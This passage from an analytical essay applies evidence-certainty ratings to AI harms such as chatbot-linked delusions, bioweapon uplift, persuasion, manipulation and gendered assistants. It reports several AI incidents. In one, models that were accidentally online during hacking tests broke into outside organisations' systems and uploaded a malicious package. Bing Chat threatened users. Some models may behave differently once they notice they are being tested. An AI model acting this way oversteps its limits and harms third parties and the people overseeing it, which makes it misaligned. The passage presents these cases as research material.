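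Mehta and colleagues acknowledge that the analysis can't prove causation. If a conversation stays on a delusional subject for an hour, both sides will keep producing delusional messages even if neither is persuading the other. The labels are also imperfect, since human raters agreed with about two thirds of the model's decisions to mark a user message as delusional. All 19 people had delusions, so the study has no comparison group.

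Two careful raters could disagree about how to classify this study as evidence that chatbots worsen existing delusions:

| Step | First rater | Second rater |
|---|---|---|
| Type of study | A comparison over time within each person, which starts at "low" | A case series, which ends at "very low" |
| Choice of participants | Acceptable, because the claim is about people who already have delusions | A serious flaw, because there are no logs from similar people whose chatbots disagreed with them |
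| Rating | Low | Very low |

Both positions follow the rules. "Very low" seems the better rating, because without that comparison we can't tell whether these people would have become just as convinced on their own. The raters would disagree less about delusions in people who had none before, because the evidence consists of a few cases and psychosis often begins in early adulthood whether or not the person uses a chatbot.

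Specialists also seem to disagree about this evidence, partly because some are assessing how certain it is and others are advising on what to do about it. *The Parallel Consultation*, a literature review, concludes that the evidence "cannot establish that chatbot interaction causes or exacerbates psychosis". Søren Dinesen Østergaard, who led the Danish study, agrees that causation is hard to prove but argues that we know enough to call chatbot use risky for people with schizophrenia or bipolar disorder. A psychiatrist can reasonably accept both positions, because asking patients about their chatbot use takes little effort and a psychotic episode can be devastating.

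Chat logs from people who didn't become ill would help most. If deluded users whose chatbots challenged them recovered sooner than similar users whose chatbots agreed, the rating for worsening could rise to "low" or higher. Morrin and colleagues suggest collecting transcripts with patients' consent and linking them to admissions, changes in medication and self-harm. They also propose supervised, low-risk experiments comparing more and less agreeable versions of a chatbot. Participants could report after each short conversation how certain they felt and whether they would consider evidence against their view, which would directly test the user's half of the feedback loop.

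## Harms that are rare, catastrophic or still to come

A scale based on evidence gives its lowest ratings to harms that have never happened. The invented claim about chatbots and insomnia still received a "very low" rating for cause, because twelve people had described sleeping badly. If a catalogue listed a chatbot-assisted epidemic and cited only arguments for expecting one, the same scale would rate it "anticipated", "unknown" and "no evidence". Researchers can wait for cases of insomnia and count them, but the aim with an epidemic is to prevent the first case. A regulator who dealt with harms in order of evidence would leave the epidemic until last.

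### The evidence dilemma

Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) call this problem the "evidence dilemma" in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, which they wrote with advice from experts nominated by more than 30 countries and international organisations. AI systems gain new abilities quickly, but evidence about the effects takes time to collect. Governments that act early may lock in measures that are ineffective or harmful, but if they wait for conclusive data, they may leave people exposed to harms they could have prevented.

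Bengio and colleagues describe the evidence as uneven. Harms from AI-generated media, for example, are well documented, but researchers studying risks that depend on future abilities have to rely on modelling, laboratory studies and theory. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it leaves governments to resolve the dilemma.

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that the evidence is biased towards certain harms, so a government that follows only the evidence will keep neglecting the others. Some harms are easier to measure. A researcher can quickly check whether a model insults a demographic group, but it takes much more work to find the subtler associations that remain after developers have trained the insults away. Companies also choose what to disclose. When Bing Chat began threatening users in February 2023, Microsoft fixed the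 problem but never published an account of the decisions that led to it.

Their argument about unprecedented harms applies most directly to a rating scale. The space shuttle Challenger flew nine successful missions before it exploded on the tenth, and the good record was one reason engineers neglected the warnings. Nine successes are weak evidence of safety, because even if every flight had a one in ten chance of disaster, nine in a row would go well 39 percent of the time (0.9⁹). An absence of past cases is similarly weak evidence when a harm has had few opportunities to occur, or when the technology has just changed.

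Casper and colleagues also give a historical reason to be suspicious of demands for evidence. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies delayed regulation for years by calling for more research. S. J. Green, once head of research at British American Tobacco, later wrote that "a demand for scientific proof is always a formula for inaction and delay". This history shows that people can abuse a demand for evidence, but not whether a particular demand is an abuse.

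Casper and colleagues' proposal is more moderate than Green's remark. They distinguish substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, from process regulation, which governs how they go about it. In food regulation, a ban on an ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts is about process. They accept that weak evidence can justify postponing substantive rules, but argue that it is a reason to adopt process rules, because requiring developers to register models, assess risks or report incidents produces the missing evidence and costs them comparatively little. They list 15 such measures.

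### The case for demanding evidence

Many on the other side were responding to particular laws. When California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, a bill on the risks of advanced models, he wrote that the state's approach must rest on empirical evidence and science. Members of Congress who opposed the bill had told him there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. SB 53, which he signed in 2025, includes a duty to report certain incidents, which Casper and colleagues would call a process rule.

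The more academic version comes from *A Path for Science- and Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2024), by Rishi Bommasani and sixteen co-authors. In a passage quoted by Casper and colleagues, they write that policymakers should pursue "highly committal policy" only for risks that meet "a high evidentiary standard". They also want research on marginal risk, the danger AI adds beyond that of existing tools such as search engines. Without that comparison, a government could restrict a chatbot for giving out information already available in university libraries.

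Casper and colleagues find the proposals in that article too vague. The article proposes a taxonomy of risks, and they say the MIT AI Risk Repository already provides one. But the Repository doesn't record whether a risk has ever materialised or what evidence there is for it. Someone who wants policy to follow evidence could reasonably reply that a list without that information is only part of what they asked for.

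The two groups disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Bommasani and his co-authors also call for a registry, testing, monitoring and incident reports, although Casper and colleagues complain that this proposal gives regulators no definite role in any of them. Neither group seems to want governments to ban things based on a guess, or to wait until there are victims before acting. They mainly disagree about what governments should require of companies in the meantime.

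A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Beware of non-evidence-based argumentation*, is much less conciliatory. It mainly criticizes confident predictions that artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most of what people can) will arrive soon. According to the post, many of these predictions rest on stories and improvised models, and putting invented numbers into a model doesn't turn them into evidence. It also describes an "evidence mismatch", in which someone uses evidence for one thing as evidence for another, such as using test scores to support a prediction about the whole economy.

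Both criticisms apply to risk catalogues. An author who cites a vignette study to show that users were injured has made the second mistake. The difficulty is with the word "evidence", which a January 2026 clarification ties to its use in evidence-based policymaking. If only strong studies count, a laboratory result, a near miss and pure speculation all fall into the same category. GRADE has four levels so that panels don't have to group them this way. The WHO panel's advice against certain antibody treatments for omicron was scientific even though it rested on laboratory tests, without clinical trials against that variant.

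### How an "if" gets lost

Philosophers had a similar argument about nanotechnology in the 2000s. Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, criticised ethicists who wrote about immortality, mind-reading machines and other results that nanotechnology might one day make possible. He noticed that their sentences start with a development that may never happen and end with a consequence that demands attention now, so the reader worries about the consequence and forgets the "if". Nordmann calls this "foreshortening the conditional".

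His most extreme example concerns ageing. If we could ever stop people from ageing, we would have to ask whether withholding the treatment amounted to murder. In the foreshortened version, anyone who doubts the research will succeed is already complicit in murder.

Risk catalogues can drop the conditions from a claim without anyone arguing badly, because most entries have a noun phrase as a title. "If models become good enough at laboratory advice, and if the advice is what attackers lack, then attacks may become more common" becomes "AI-enabled bioterrorism". The title omits both conditions, which are the parts researchers could investigate. Nordmann contrasts his examples with a warning that the Netherlands will be under water within decades if global warming continues. The "if" in that warning made people ask whether the trend would continue and whether they could stop it.

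Nordmann also argues that ethical concern is scarce, so time spent on incredible futures is taken from present problems. This is harder to accept as a rule for catalogues, because ethicists would have to think about a scenario before they could decide it was too remote to consider. Scenarios that once seemed incredible can also become real. One of his examples was that if machine intelligence leads to ever greater machine agency, then criminal law must hold machines responsible. Companies now sell AI agents that act with limited supervision, so the premise has largely come true, whether or not the conclusion follows.

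Later writers have defended speculation on practical grounds. *The relationship between speculation and translation in bioethics* argues that it can be a first step before applied work on a topic, or a new way of looking at a current topic.

Another defence is that severity can make up for a low probability. Suppose an event would kill a million people and has a one in 10,000 chance of happening in a given year. The expected loss is 100 deaths a year, which would justify considerable effort. But nobody has measured that probability. If the plausible range is one in 1,000 to one in ten million, the expected loss is between 1,000 deaths a year and one death every ten years. The top of that range is 10,000 times the bottom, so the frequency would be "unknown" on the illustrative scale. The calculation is a reason to investigate the event, but a regulator can't use it to decide how much to spend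 on prevention. An entry that showed only the 100 deaths would present a guess as a finding.

### Strong advice on weak evidence

GRADE can be defended against the charge that it penalises foresight, because its certainty ratings don't settle what to do. Guyatt and colleagues reserve strong recommendations for evidence of high or moderate certainty "under all but special circumstances". The GRADE handbook lists five situations that can justify an exception, and in each the panel would have little to regret if later evidence proved its advice wrong.

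The medical examples below come from the handbook and from MAGICapp. The AI examples are illustrations, and no panel has ruled on them.

| Situation | Strong recommendation | Medical example | AI case that might fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Life is in danger and the benefit is uncertain | For the measure | An influenza drug for avian flu, based on studies of seasonal flu | Connecting a suicidal user to a crisis line |
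| The benefit is uncertain and the harm or cost is well established | Against | Head-to-toe scans to look for cancer | Banning companion apps for adults, if good studies showed that many would lose something valuable |
| Two options may work equally well, and one is clearly safer or cheaper | For the safer or cheaper one | Clearing a stomach infection instead of using radiotherapy for an early lymphoma | Two ways to check users' ages, one of which stores their passports |
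| Two options are known to work equally well, and one may be more harmful | Against the riskier one | Certain newer blood thinners for women planning a pregnancy | Two equally useful versions of a chatbot, one of which may reinforce delusions |
| An option may cause catastrophic harm | Against | Testosterone for men with prostate cancer | Publishing a model that may help people make weapons |

The fourth row may be the most useful for chatbots. Evidence that an agreeable chatbot worsens delusions is rated "very low", but a company choosing between two equally helpful versions loses little by releasing the less agreeable one.

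People worried about catastrophe need the last row, but publishing an AI model doesn't fit it neatly. Publishing a model means releasing its weights, the numbers that make it work, so that anyone can run it. Bengio and colleagues point out that nobody can recall a published model and that its safeguards are easier to remove, which strengthens the case for caution. They also write that open models have considerable benefits for research and business. Under the GRADE handbook's version of the guidance, which describes an option with "modest benefits", a very useful model wouldn't qualify. MAGICapp's table allows the size of the benefit to vary.

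Both versions also assume some evidence of the catastrophe, even if its certainty is very low. For example, doctors had low-certainty evidence that testosterone helps prostate cancer spread. A danger supported only by argument would not meet that condition, so the exception doesn't cover the most speculative entries in a catalogue.

The exception can support opposite policies, depending on which option counts as the intervention. If the intervention is the release of a model, the exception supports holding the model back. Someone who fears that regulation would give a decisive advantage to a hostile government could treat the regulation as the intervention and use the same exception against it. The question about regret helps if people ask it of each option. If a company adds safeguards to its answers about dangerous biology and the danger turns out to be imaginary, some students and scientists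 will have had legitimate questions refused. If every country stopped developing AI because of the same imaginary danger, the loss could include medical treatments that nobody discovered.

Panels use these exceptions loosely. *Strong recommendations from low certainty evidence* (Chong, Sharp and colleagues, 2023) examined eight Irish national guidelines with 151 strong recommendations. Only 55 of these had evidence of high or moderate certainty, while 78 had evidence of low or very low certainty and 18 had no supporting studies. The researchers could match about 70 percent of the 78 to one of the five situations, usually the life-threatening one, but no guideline had named the situation it was relying on. They matched none to catastrophic harm. Half of the guidelines dealt with emergencies, where good trials are scarce, so weak evidence may be more common in this sample than in guidelines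 generally. A regulator who wants to act on weak evidence about AI should state which exception applies, so that others can check whether it does.

Panels can also recommend using a treatment only in research if the evidence is insufficient, more research could settle the question, and the research is worth its cost. Similarly, an AI developer could give a new model to biosecurity researchers before releasing it to the public. The handbook also discourages panels from withholding a recommendation because evidence is poor, quoting the US Preventive Services Task Force's statement that decision makers "do not have the luxury of waiting for certain evidence".

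### Evidence from before the first case

An anticipated harm can have evidence of its own. Four kinds are especially useful, and each has a characteristic weakness.

**Capability tests** measure whether a system can do what the harm requires. Bengio and colleagues mention a competition in which an AI agent found 77 percent of the vulnerabilities in real software. Such a result supports only the claim about capability, the first of the four that catalogues tend to merge. A test that finds no dangerous ability is also less reassuring than it used to be, because models now more often distinguish tests from real use and may behave differently in each.

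**Controlled studies with people** test whether a model's ability makes a difference to what people can do. Researchers give some participants a model and others only the tools they already had, then compare how far each group gets with a harmless version of the task. The comparison estimates marginal risk, which is the risk the model adds beyond those existing tools. The weakness is that the harmless task differs from the harmful one, so the results may not carry over.

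Near misses show that most of the steps towards a harm have already happened outside a laboratory. Bing Chat's threats hurt nobody because it had no means of carrying them out, but they showed that a company could release a chatbot to the public without noticing that it would threaten people. Near misses are useful only if someone reports them, and the company involved usually has the least reason to do so.

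Researchers can use evidence about similar technologies to assess a new one. Doctors recommended an influenza drug for avian flu because it seemed to help against seasonal flu. The comparison fails if the new technology differs in the respect that matters. Research on social media could mislead people about companion apps, for example, because a feed of other people's photographs doesn't reply to a lonely teenager's messages as a companion app does.

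Predictions can also lead people to the evidence. Casper and colleagues quote a history of research on global warming and the ozone hole, in which scientists predicted damage before anyone had detected it, and people looked for it because of the prediction. An entry marked "anticipated" can prompt the same kind of search if it describes the first signs to look for.

### Whether chatbots help people make pathogens

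The claim that chatbots can help people make pathogens is a good test case for separating anticipated from observed harms, because the harm could be enormous and many authors have repeated the claim. When Hagendorff traced it in early 2024, he found that it rested on only a handful of experiments.

The case for listing biological misuse of AI as a harm involves at least three claims. The first is that models can supply relevant knowledge, which is no longer in much doubt. Bengio and colleagues report that general-purpose systems can provide expert-level details about pathogens and laboratory instructions. The second is that a person with a model gets further than the same person without one. The third is that somebody has used a model to cause an outbreak. Bengio and colleagues describe fraud and cyberattacks that have already occurred through misuse, but their summary of biological risks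 covers only what models can provide and what developers fear. On that evidence, the biological harm is still anticipated.

People disagree about the second claim. In 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices make such weapons. This statement is easy to misquote. It describes the limits of the tests, and citing it as evidence that the models do help turns a precaution into a finding, much as the papers Greenberg studied turned hypotheses into facts. The developers' decision was still reasonable, because extra safeguards on a narrow set of questions do not affect most users and the possible harm is catastrophic. This makes the case for the safeguards close to GRADE's fifth situation.

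Bengio and colleagues add that it is hard to assess how much material barriers still hold people back. An attacker also needs equipment, supplies and practical skill. If those are the real obstacles, even excellent written advice may change little. Even a high score on a biology exam can't show how much these barriers matter.

A controlled study can come closer. In a hypothetical example, researchers recruit 200 people with no laboratory training to attempt a series of harmless tasks that call for similar skills. A random half may use a chatbot and the internet, while the others may use only the internet. Twelve people in the chatbot group finish the series, compared with eight in the other group.

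The difference is 4 percentage points, with a 95 percent confidence interval from about −4 to 12. This is not statistically significant, but the chatbot could still have raised the success rate from 8 percent to 20 percent, or lowered it. Reliably detecting a true rise from 8 to 12 percent (with 80 percent power) would require about 880 people in each group, which would be very expensive for laboratory work. Small studies of rare successes will therefore often be inconclusive, and people on both sides of the debate will be able to cite them.

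The rating would go like this:

| Step | Judgement | Certainty after this step |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | Randomised comparison of people | High |
| Risk of bias | Participants know which tools they have, but whether they finish is easy to verify | High |
| Imprecision | The interval includes both a large increase and no help at all | Moderate |
| Indirectness | Harmless tasks stand in for dangerous ones | Low |
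| Indirectness | Volunteers stand in for people who want to cause harm, and the model may be out of date | Low or very low |

The rating up to the third step covers whether chatbots help novices with laboratory tasks. The last two steps apply only when someone uses the study to support the claim about weapons. A catalogue should give both ratings, because a reader who sees only "very low" could easily think that nobody had run a trial.

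The average participant's result may also be a poor measure of the risk. One success could be enough for a disaster, so the risk depends on a few capable and determined people. They might gain more from a chatbot than an average volunteer because they would know which answers to distrust, or less because they could have managed without it. A trial of 200 beginners can't show which is true. A second trial with trained biologists would help, though its results would be more dangerous to publish.

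### A harm that moved from anticipated to observed

On 30 July 2026, Anthropic, the company that makes Claude, disclosed that its models had broken into the computer systems of three outside organisations during tests. In these tests, a model has to get into another machine on a network and retrieve a hidden piece of text. The models were running without their usual safeguards against hacking, as is normal in such tests. Anthropic had told them that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet.

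By September Anthropic had disclosed a fourth incident. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the company judged that the models had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted signs that their surroundings were real. One model had uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The company found no attempt at concealment.

People had long warned that an AI agent might attack systems nobody had asked it to attack. These break-ins make that an observed harm. They are at most a warning sign of loss of control, which Bengio and colleagues define as a situation with no clear way for anyone to regain control.

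The misconfiguration was a human error, but even Hoffmann and Frase's strict standard does not require the system to be the only cause of a harm. A model that noticed it was on the real internet and stopped would not have broken into anything.

These cases also come with a figure for exposure, which incident databases nearly always lack. Anthropic found the first three incidents by reviewing 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. That is a rate of about one in 47,000, with a 95 percent confidence interval from roughly one in 230,000 to one in 16,000. The rate applies only to those runs, not to ordinary use of Claude, because the models had instructions to break into something and lacked their usual safeguards.

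The company was also investigating itself, so its account counts as "observed, report only" on the illustrative scale. The higher answer requires someone independent to have examined the record. Anthropic has signed an agreement that gives METR, an independent evaluator, access to transcripts and lets employees share confidential information. A separate incident already has an outside source. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the UK's AI Security Institute reported on 4 August that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorised actions on the live internet during one of the institute's own tests, in which the testers had deliberately given the model internet access.

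The first three break-ins had already happened when Anthropic began its review. A catalogue published between those break-ins and the review would have marked the harm "anticipated", which would have been correct under the usual definition because nobody had yet documented a case.

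## What changes in a catalogue once each claim is rated

Weidinger and colleagues' marks are now five years old. Their three risks for conversational agents are a good test of the illustrative scale because researchers have studied one of them a lot since 2021 and the other two much less. Each rating below dates from December 2026 and lists the systems that researchers studied, so that readers can tell when it has gone out of date.

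### Overreliance on chatbots that seem human

Weidinger and colleagues marked this risk "anticipated". Their entry contains at least three claims: that a human-like manner makes people trust a chatbot too much, that this trust harms them, and that people blame the chatbot, rather than the company that built it, for its mistakes.

For the first claim, the entry cites a 2012 study by Kim and Sundar, in which people gave more credence to information from a more human-like chatbot. If the study counts as an experiment, the evidence starts at "high". It drops to "very low" because credence is only a surrogate for reliance, the chatbots of 2012 didn't use large language models, and there is only one study. A search for newer experiments could raise that rating. The harm from relying on a chatbot is rated separately, "low" for thinking tasks and "very low" for people who act on unsafe replies. For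 the claim about blame, the entry gives an argument and a comparison with earlier technologies.

| Claim | Has it happened? | How often? | Does AI cause it? | Systems studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human-like manner makes people rely on chatbots where they shouldn't | Observed, report only | Unknown | Very low | Chatbots from 2012 |
| People blame the chatbot instead of its maker | Anticipated | Unknown | No evidence | None |

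"Observed" in the first row means people have relied on chatbots when they shouldn't have, like the man who delayed treatment after ChatGPT reassured him. Nobody knows whether a more machine-like chatbot would have reassured him less.

### Exploited trust

The second risk was also "anticipated" in 2021, and its entry has changed the most. It combines two worries, that chatbots will get private information out of people and that they will steer what people think.

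Zhan, Carrillo and colleagues (2025) tested the first worry in *Malicious LLM-Based Conversational AI Makes Users Reveal Personal Information*. They randomly assigned 502 people to one of 12 chatbots, nine of which had instructions to collect personal details. More than 90 percent of people who talked to those nine disclosed personal details, compared with 24 percent of people who received a form asking for them. The blunter chatbots collected the most, but users trusted them less and often lied. In a sample that the researchers checked, 33 of the 40 people who gave false details had talked to a blunt chatbot. A more sympathetic type collected less than the blunt ones but more than an ordinary chatbot, and users trusted it as much as the ordinary one.

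The trial's evidence starts at "high" and drops one level for indirectness, because the participants were paid volunteers and the models, two small and one large, are now old. The participants' details also went to a university and nobody misused them, so the trial documents disclosure but not the harm that might follow.

Persuasion trials give very different results depending on how the conversation starts. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, ran three experiments with 76,977 people and 19 models, on 707 political issues. Models became up to 51 percent more persuasive with extra training and up to 27 percent more persuasive with different prompts. Where these methods made a model more persuasive, they also made its claims less accurate.

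People in such experiments discuss politics because a researcher has asked them to. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested what happens when people mostly choose their own subjects. They recruited 3,160 American voters, who used a custom-built assistant for four weeks. For the next eight weeks, a randomly chosen group used a version instructed to argue against their view on universal basic income, a regular payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. Their views moved by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group used the ordinary assistant and then had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view. Their views moved by 0.36 standard deviations. In a yes-or-no vote on paying everyone $1,500 a month, the hidden instructions would have shifted about 1 percent of votes and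 the open argument about 21 percent.

One reason for the difference is that the stealthy assistant had few openings to bring up basic income. It did so in about 3.4 percent of conversations, and 40 percent of its users never saw a mention, even though the researchers added economic news and suggested topics to create more openings. Rarity is only part of the explanation. Even among people who did receive an argument, the estimated shift was only 0.068 standard deviations, perhaps because a passing remark is less persuasive than a debate.

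How to rate this result depends on the smallest shift that matters. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 0 to 0.069 standard deviations. If a shift below 0.1 makes no practical difference to a person, the whole interval is below the threshold, and raters can be fairly certain that the effect is small. They should still lower the certainty rating by one level because the trial covered one issue, three states and a deliberately restrained instruction. In a close election, a shift of one percentage point could matter. The interval for votes runs from −1.6 to 3.7 points, so the trial gives only "low" certainty about whether stealthy persuasion could change the outcome.

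Something like stealthy persuasion has already happened, but it was not hidden. In May 2025, the chatbot Grok began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in conversations about baseball and sinus treatments. Velez and colleagues use the episode to illustrate the fear that a company could steer its users. It is unknown whether the episode changed anyone's mind.

The 2021 entry is more concerned with manipulation, which bypasses a person's reasoning, than with persuasion, which can be honest. Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues, including Weidinger, studied manipulation in *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) with 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants either discussed a public policy, an investment or a food supplement with Gemini 3 Pro or read one-sided information cards. In the policy conversations, when the model was instructed to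 use manipulative tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, 30.3 percent of its replies contained at least one. The figure was 8.8 percent when the model had only a hidden goal and an instruction not to deceive.

More manipulation did not reliably produce more persuasion. On public policy, the two versions of the model changed people's minds about equally often. The version with openly manipulative instructions did better on supplements and on one measure for investments. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change of mind. The rating for the evidence that manipulative tactics add to a chatbot's influence therefore drops one level for inconsistency and another for indirectness, since participants risked only a small bonus on invented products. Google DeepMind also tested its own company's model, so its finding that the model manipulates counts as "observed, report only".

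| Claim | Has it happened? | How often? | Does AI cause it? | Systems studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbots built to collect personal details get more of them | Disclosure: observed, record checked. Misuse of the details: anticipated | Unknown | Moderate | Llama 3, Mistral 7B |
| A chatbot changes people's views by openly arguing with them | Observed, record checked | Unknown | Moderate, because people reported their own views and could tell what the chatbot wanted | 19 models from 2025 or earlier; DeepSeek V3.2 and Claude Sonnet 5 |
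| A chatbot changes people's views through remarks in everyday use | Remarks: observed, report only. Changed views: observed in one trial | Unknown, but openings are rare | Moderate certainty that the effect on a person is small | DeepSeek V3.2, Claude Sonnet 5 |
| Manipulative tactics make a chatbot more persuasive | Observed, report only | Unknown | Low | Gemini 3 Pro |

There is also some evidence on a remedy, which is to notify people when a chatbot uses a manipulative tactic. In *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026), people talked to a chatbot with a hidden aim, and some of them saw these notices. Those who saw them moved 3.3 points towards the chatbot's aim on a 100-point scale, compared with 15.3 points for the others.

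### Implied gender and ethnicity

The third risk is that assistants promote stereotypes by implying a gender or an ethnic identity. Weidinger and colleagues marked only this one of the three as "observed", and the evidence about products is still good. *Gender Ambiguity in Voice Based Assistants* (Mooshammer and Etzrodt, 2022) cites a 2019 estimate that around 70 percent of voice assistants offered only a female voice. *A large-scale analysis of public-facing, community-built chatbots on Character.AI* (2025) found that the characters' opening messages portray the user as more feminine and less powerful than the other people in the story.

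The worry is that such products make people think less of women, but most of the research addresses a different question. *AI's assigned gender affects how we interact with it* (Bazazi, Karpus and Yasseri, 2025) describes evidence that people apply their existing stereotypes to gendered machines. *How Can I Help You?* tests whether sexist attitudes affect which gender people find appropriate for a chatbot. *Gender Biases in Error Mitigation by Voice Assistants* (2023) reports an experiment in which men interrupted a voice assistant more often than women did, whatever its gender. All three concern what people bring to the machine. To find out whether using it changes their attitudes, researchers have to measure those attitudes after people have used different kinds of assistant. A 2026 experiment with 202 people did this, testing whether talking to an agreeable female chatbot changed how far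 they endorsed gender stereotypes.

A headline can easily obscure the difference between observed and anticipated harms. Live Science's *'The problem isn't just Siri or Alexa'* describes feminine assistants as "entrenching harmful gender stereotypes". The article reports how often users abuse or sexualise such assistants, and raises the concern that this behaviour "could spill over into social relationships".

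| Claim | Has it happened? | How often? | Does AI cause it? | Systems studied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Assistants present women in stereotyped ways | Observed, record checked | About 70% of voice assistants had only a female voice in 2019; unknown for chatbots | Not in question, since the stereotype is in the product | Voice assistants, Character.AI |
| Using such assistants strengthens people's stereotypes | Anticipated in everyday use | Unknown | Not yet rated | Chatbots presented as male or female |

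The second claim is "not yet rated" because one experiment with 202 people, divided among four versions of a chatbot, can't settle it. An editor should look for other experiments before rating it. Ethnicity needs a separate entry. Weidinger and colleagues cite research showing that AI systems tend to appear white, but they describe those systems as non-linguistic, so the "observed" mark rested on evidence about a different kind of product.

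A company can act on the first row without waiting for the second. Offering a voice of ambiguous gender is cheap. *A Systematic Review of Ethical Concerns with Voice Assistants* (2022) reports that some studies found it doesn't reduce users' trust, although researchers disagree about whether such voices are worthwhile.

### Longer lists and visible gaps

The catalogue now has eight entries instead of three, although none of the dangers has grown. A catalogue's length depends on how finely its authors divide their subject, so a count such as "1,725 risks" doesn't measure danger. The number of claims with each rating is more informative. For instance, seven of the eight claims have no estimate of how often the harm happens.

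The ratings also change which entry looks best supported. In 2021 a reader would have chosen the one on stereotypes, because it was the only one marked "observed". Now several randomised trials support the entry on exploited trust, while hardly anyone has tested the central worry about stereotypes.

A funder could use the table to decide which research to fund. The most obvious gap is in evidence of how often harms occur, and companies could fill part of it from their own records. Velez and colleagues cite an analysis by Anthropic of American conversations with Claude in late September 2026, a few weeks before the midterm elections. About 0.51 percent were about elections or voting, and about 0.01 percent asked for a voting recommendation. These figures measure how often a chatbot has an opportunity to influence a vote, but not how often it does so.

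Severity needs a column of its own as well, as four claims show:

| Claim | Certainty that AI causes it | Likelihood | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| A chatbot invents a reference | Not in question | High | Usually slight |
| A chatbot's remarks in everyday use shift someone's politics | Moderate, that the shift is small | Unknown | Slight for one person, possibly serious in a close election |
| A chatbot worsens a delusion | Very low | Unknown; clinicians have noted it in one or two of every 10,000 patients | Severe |
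| Someone uses a chatbot to start an epidemic | Very low at most | Unknown | Catastrophic |

Sorted by certainty, the invented reference comes first and the epidemic last. Sorted by severity, the order reverses.

### Ranking by expert opinion

The main alternative to rating the evidence is to ask experts. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) did this for the 24 subdomains of the MIT AI Risk Repository in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's answers and reasons, and revise their own. The study ran three rounds between September and November 2025 with 272 experts from 37 countries, and 214 of them completed all three rounds.

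Experts rated the severity only of risks they knew about, so the number of raters per risk ranged from 34 to 163. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, by how likely they thought each level was over the next five years. They did this once assuming that companies and governments carry on as they are, and once assuming that practical, affordable safety measures are in place.

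| Risk | Mean severity, out of 5 | Average chance of catastrophe by 2030 if nothing changes |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 3.49 | 21.5% |
| Competition between developers or states | 3.49 | 16.6% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% |
| Concentration of power | 3.47 | 18.0% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% |

The experts gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10 percent chance of catastrophe. With safety measures, five stayed above 10 percent and all 24 were still at 5 percent or more.

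Letting experts spread their points records their uncertainty well, but the mean hides much of it. An expert who puts all 100 points on level 3 and one who puts 50 on level 1 and 50 on level 5 both produce a mean of 3, but only the second gives catastrophe a 50% chance. The first three risks in the table have the same mean, but their chances of catastrophe differ by up to five percentage points. Saeri and colleagues publish the full distributions for this reason, and found that experts disagreed most about the extremes.

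"Catastrophe" covers very different events, including more than a million deaths, a loss of $100 billion or a permanent authoritarian regime. A 12.8 percent chance of catastrophe from false information is therefore the chance of any such event, not of a million deaths alone. Saeri and colleagues describe the numbers as summaries of expert belief, not calibrated frequencies. They note that many of their experts volunteered and may be more worried than their colleagues, and that specialists tend to give extreme events higher probabilities than forecasters with a good record do.

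Overreliance, one of the worries about chatbots, ranked 20th of 24 for severity but eighth when all the experts named the three risks that concerned them most. Saeri and colleagues suggest that the severity scale may not have fully captured people's concerns. Its ten categories of harm include property damage and privacy but not psychological harm. The study's definition of overreliance also includes malicious people exploiting trust, so it combines two of the 2021 entries. An expert who worried about only one of them still had to give a single answer for both.

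Expert opinion is still useful where there are no data. A trial can't estimate the chance of a catastrophe that has never happened, and a regulator needs some number, even a rough one, to compare the risk with other dangers. A catalogue could put the Delphi estimates in the likelihood column, labelled "expert estimate", and leave the certainty column unchanged, because agreement among 272 people who have read the same papers adds no new evidence about cause.

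### Whether ratings change decisions

Rating each claim is worthwhile only if it changes people's decisions. Medicine has the longest record of such ratings. Chong and colleagues' review of eight Irish national guidelines showed that panels often make strong recommendations on weak evidence. Their data also include 51 conditional recommendations, so we can calculate how often panels chose a strong recommendation at each level of certainty.

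| Certainty of evidence | Strong | Conditional | Share that are strong |
|---|---|---|---|
| High | 24 | 1 | 96% |
| Moderate | 31 | 11 | 74% |
| Low | 18 | 29 | 38% |
| Very low | 60 | 7 | 90% |
| No studies | 18 | 3 | 86% |

The panels became more cautious as the evidence weakened from "high" to "low", as GRADE intends, but this caution disappeared when the evidence was "very low". Perhaps panels with almost no evidence fall back on what they already believe, or perhaps the right action is often obvious for the questions with the worst evidence. Emergencies explain some of this. In five of the eight guidelines, every strong recommendation rested on low or very low certainty evidence or on no studies, and three of those five were about emergencies. The other two were about assessing risk in pregnancy and screening hospital patients for malnutrition.

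This is discouraging for rating claims about chatbots, because most claims that chatbots harm people are rated "very low", and the ratings seem to have restrained these panels least at that level.

A strong recommendation on weak evidence can be reasonable, so it also matters whether the panel had a good reason for it. *Comprehensive consideration of multiple determinants from evidence to recommendations in guidelines* compares guidelines that used GRADE with guidelines for traditional Chinese medicine. Reviewers judged 91 of 104 such recommendations (87.5 percent) appropriate in the GRADE guidelines, compared with 19 of 504 (3.8 percent) in the others. The two groups also differed in their treatments and probably in their panels' training, so GRADE may explain only part of the gap.

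A better test would follow the same panels before and after they adopted GRADE, but no such study appears to have been published. The evidence that grading improves decisions is therefore weak by GRADE's own standards. Regulators who adopt ratings for AI could help by recording what they would have decided without the ratings.

### What ratings cost, and how people could misuse them

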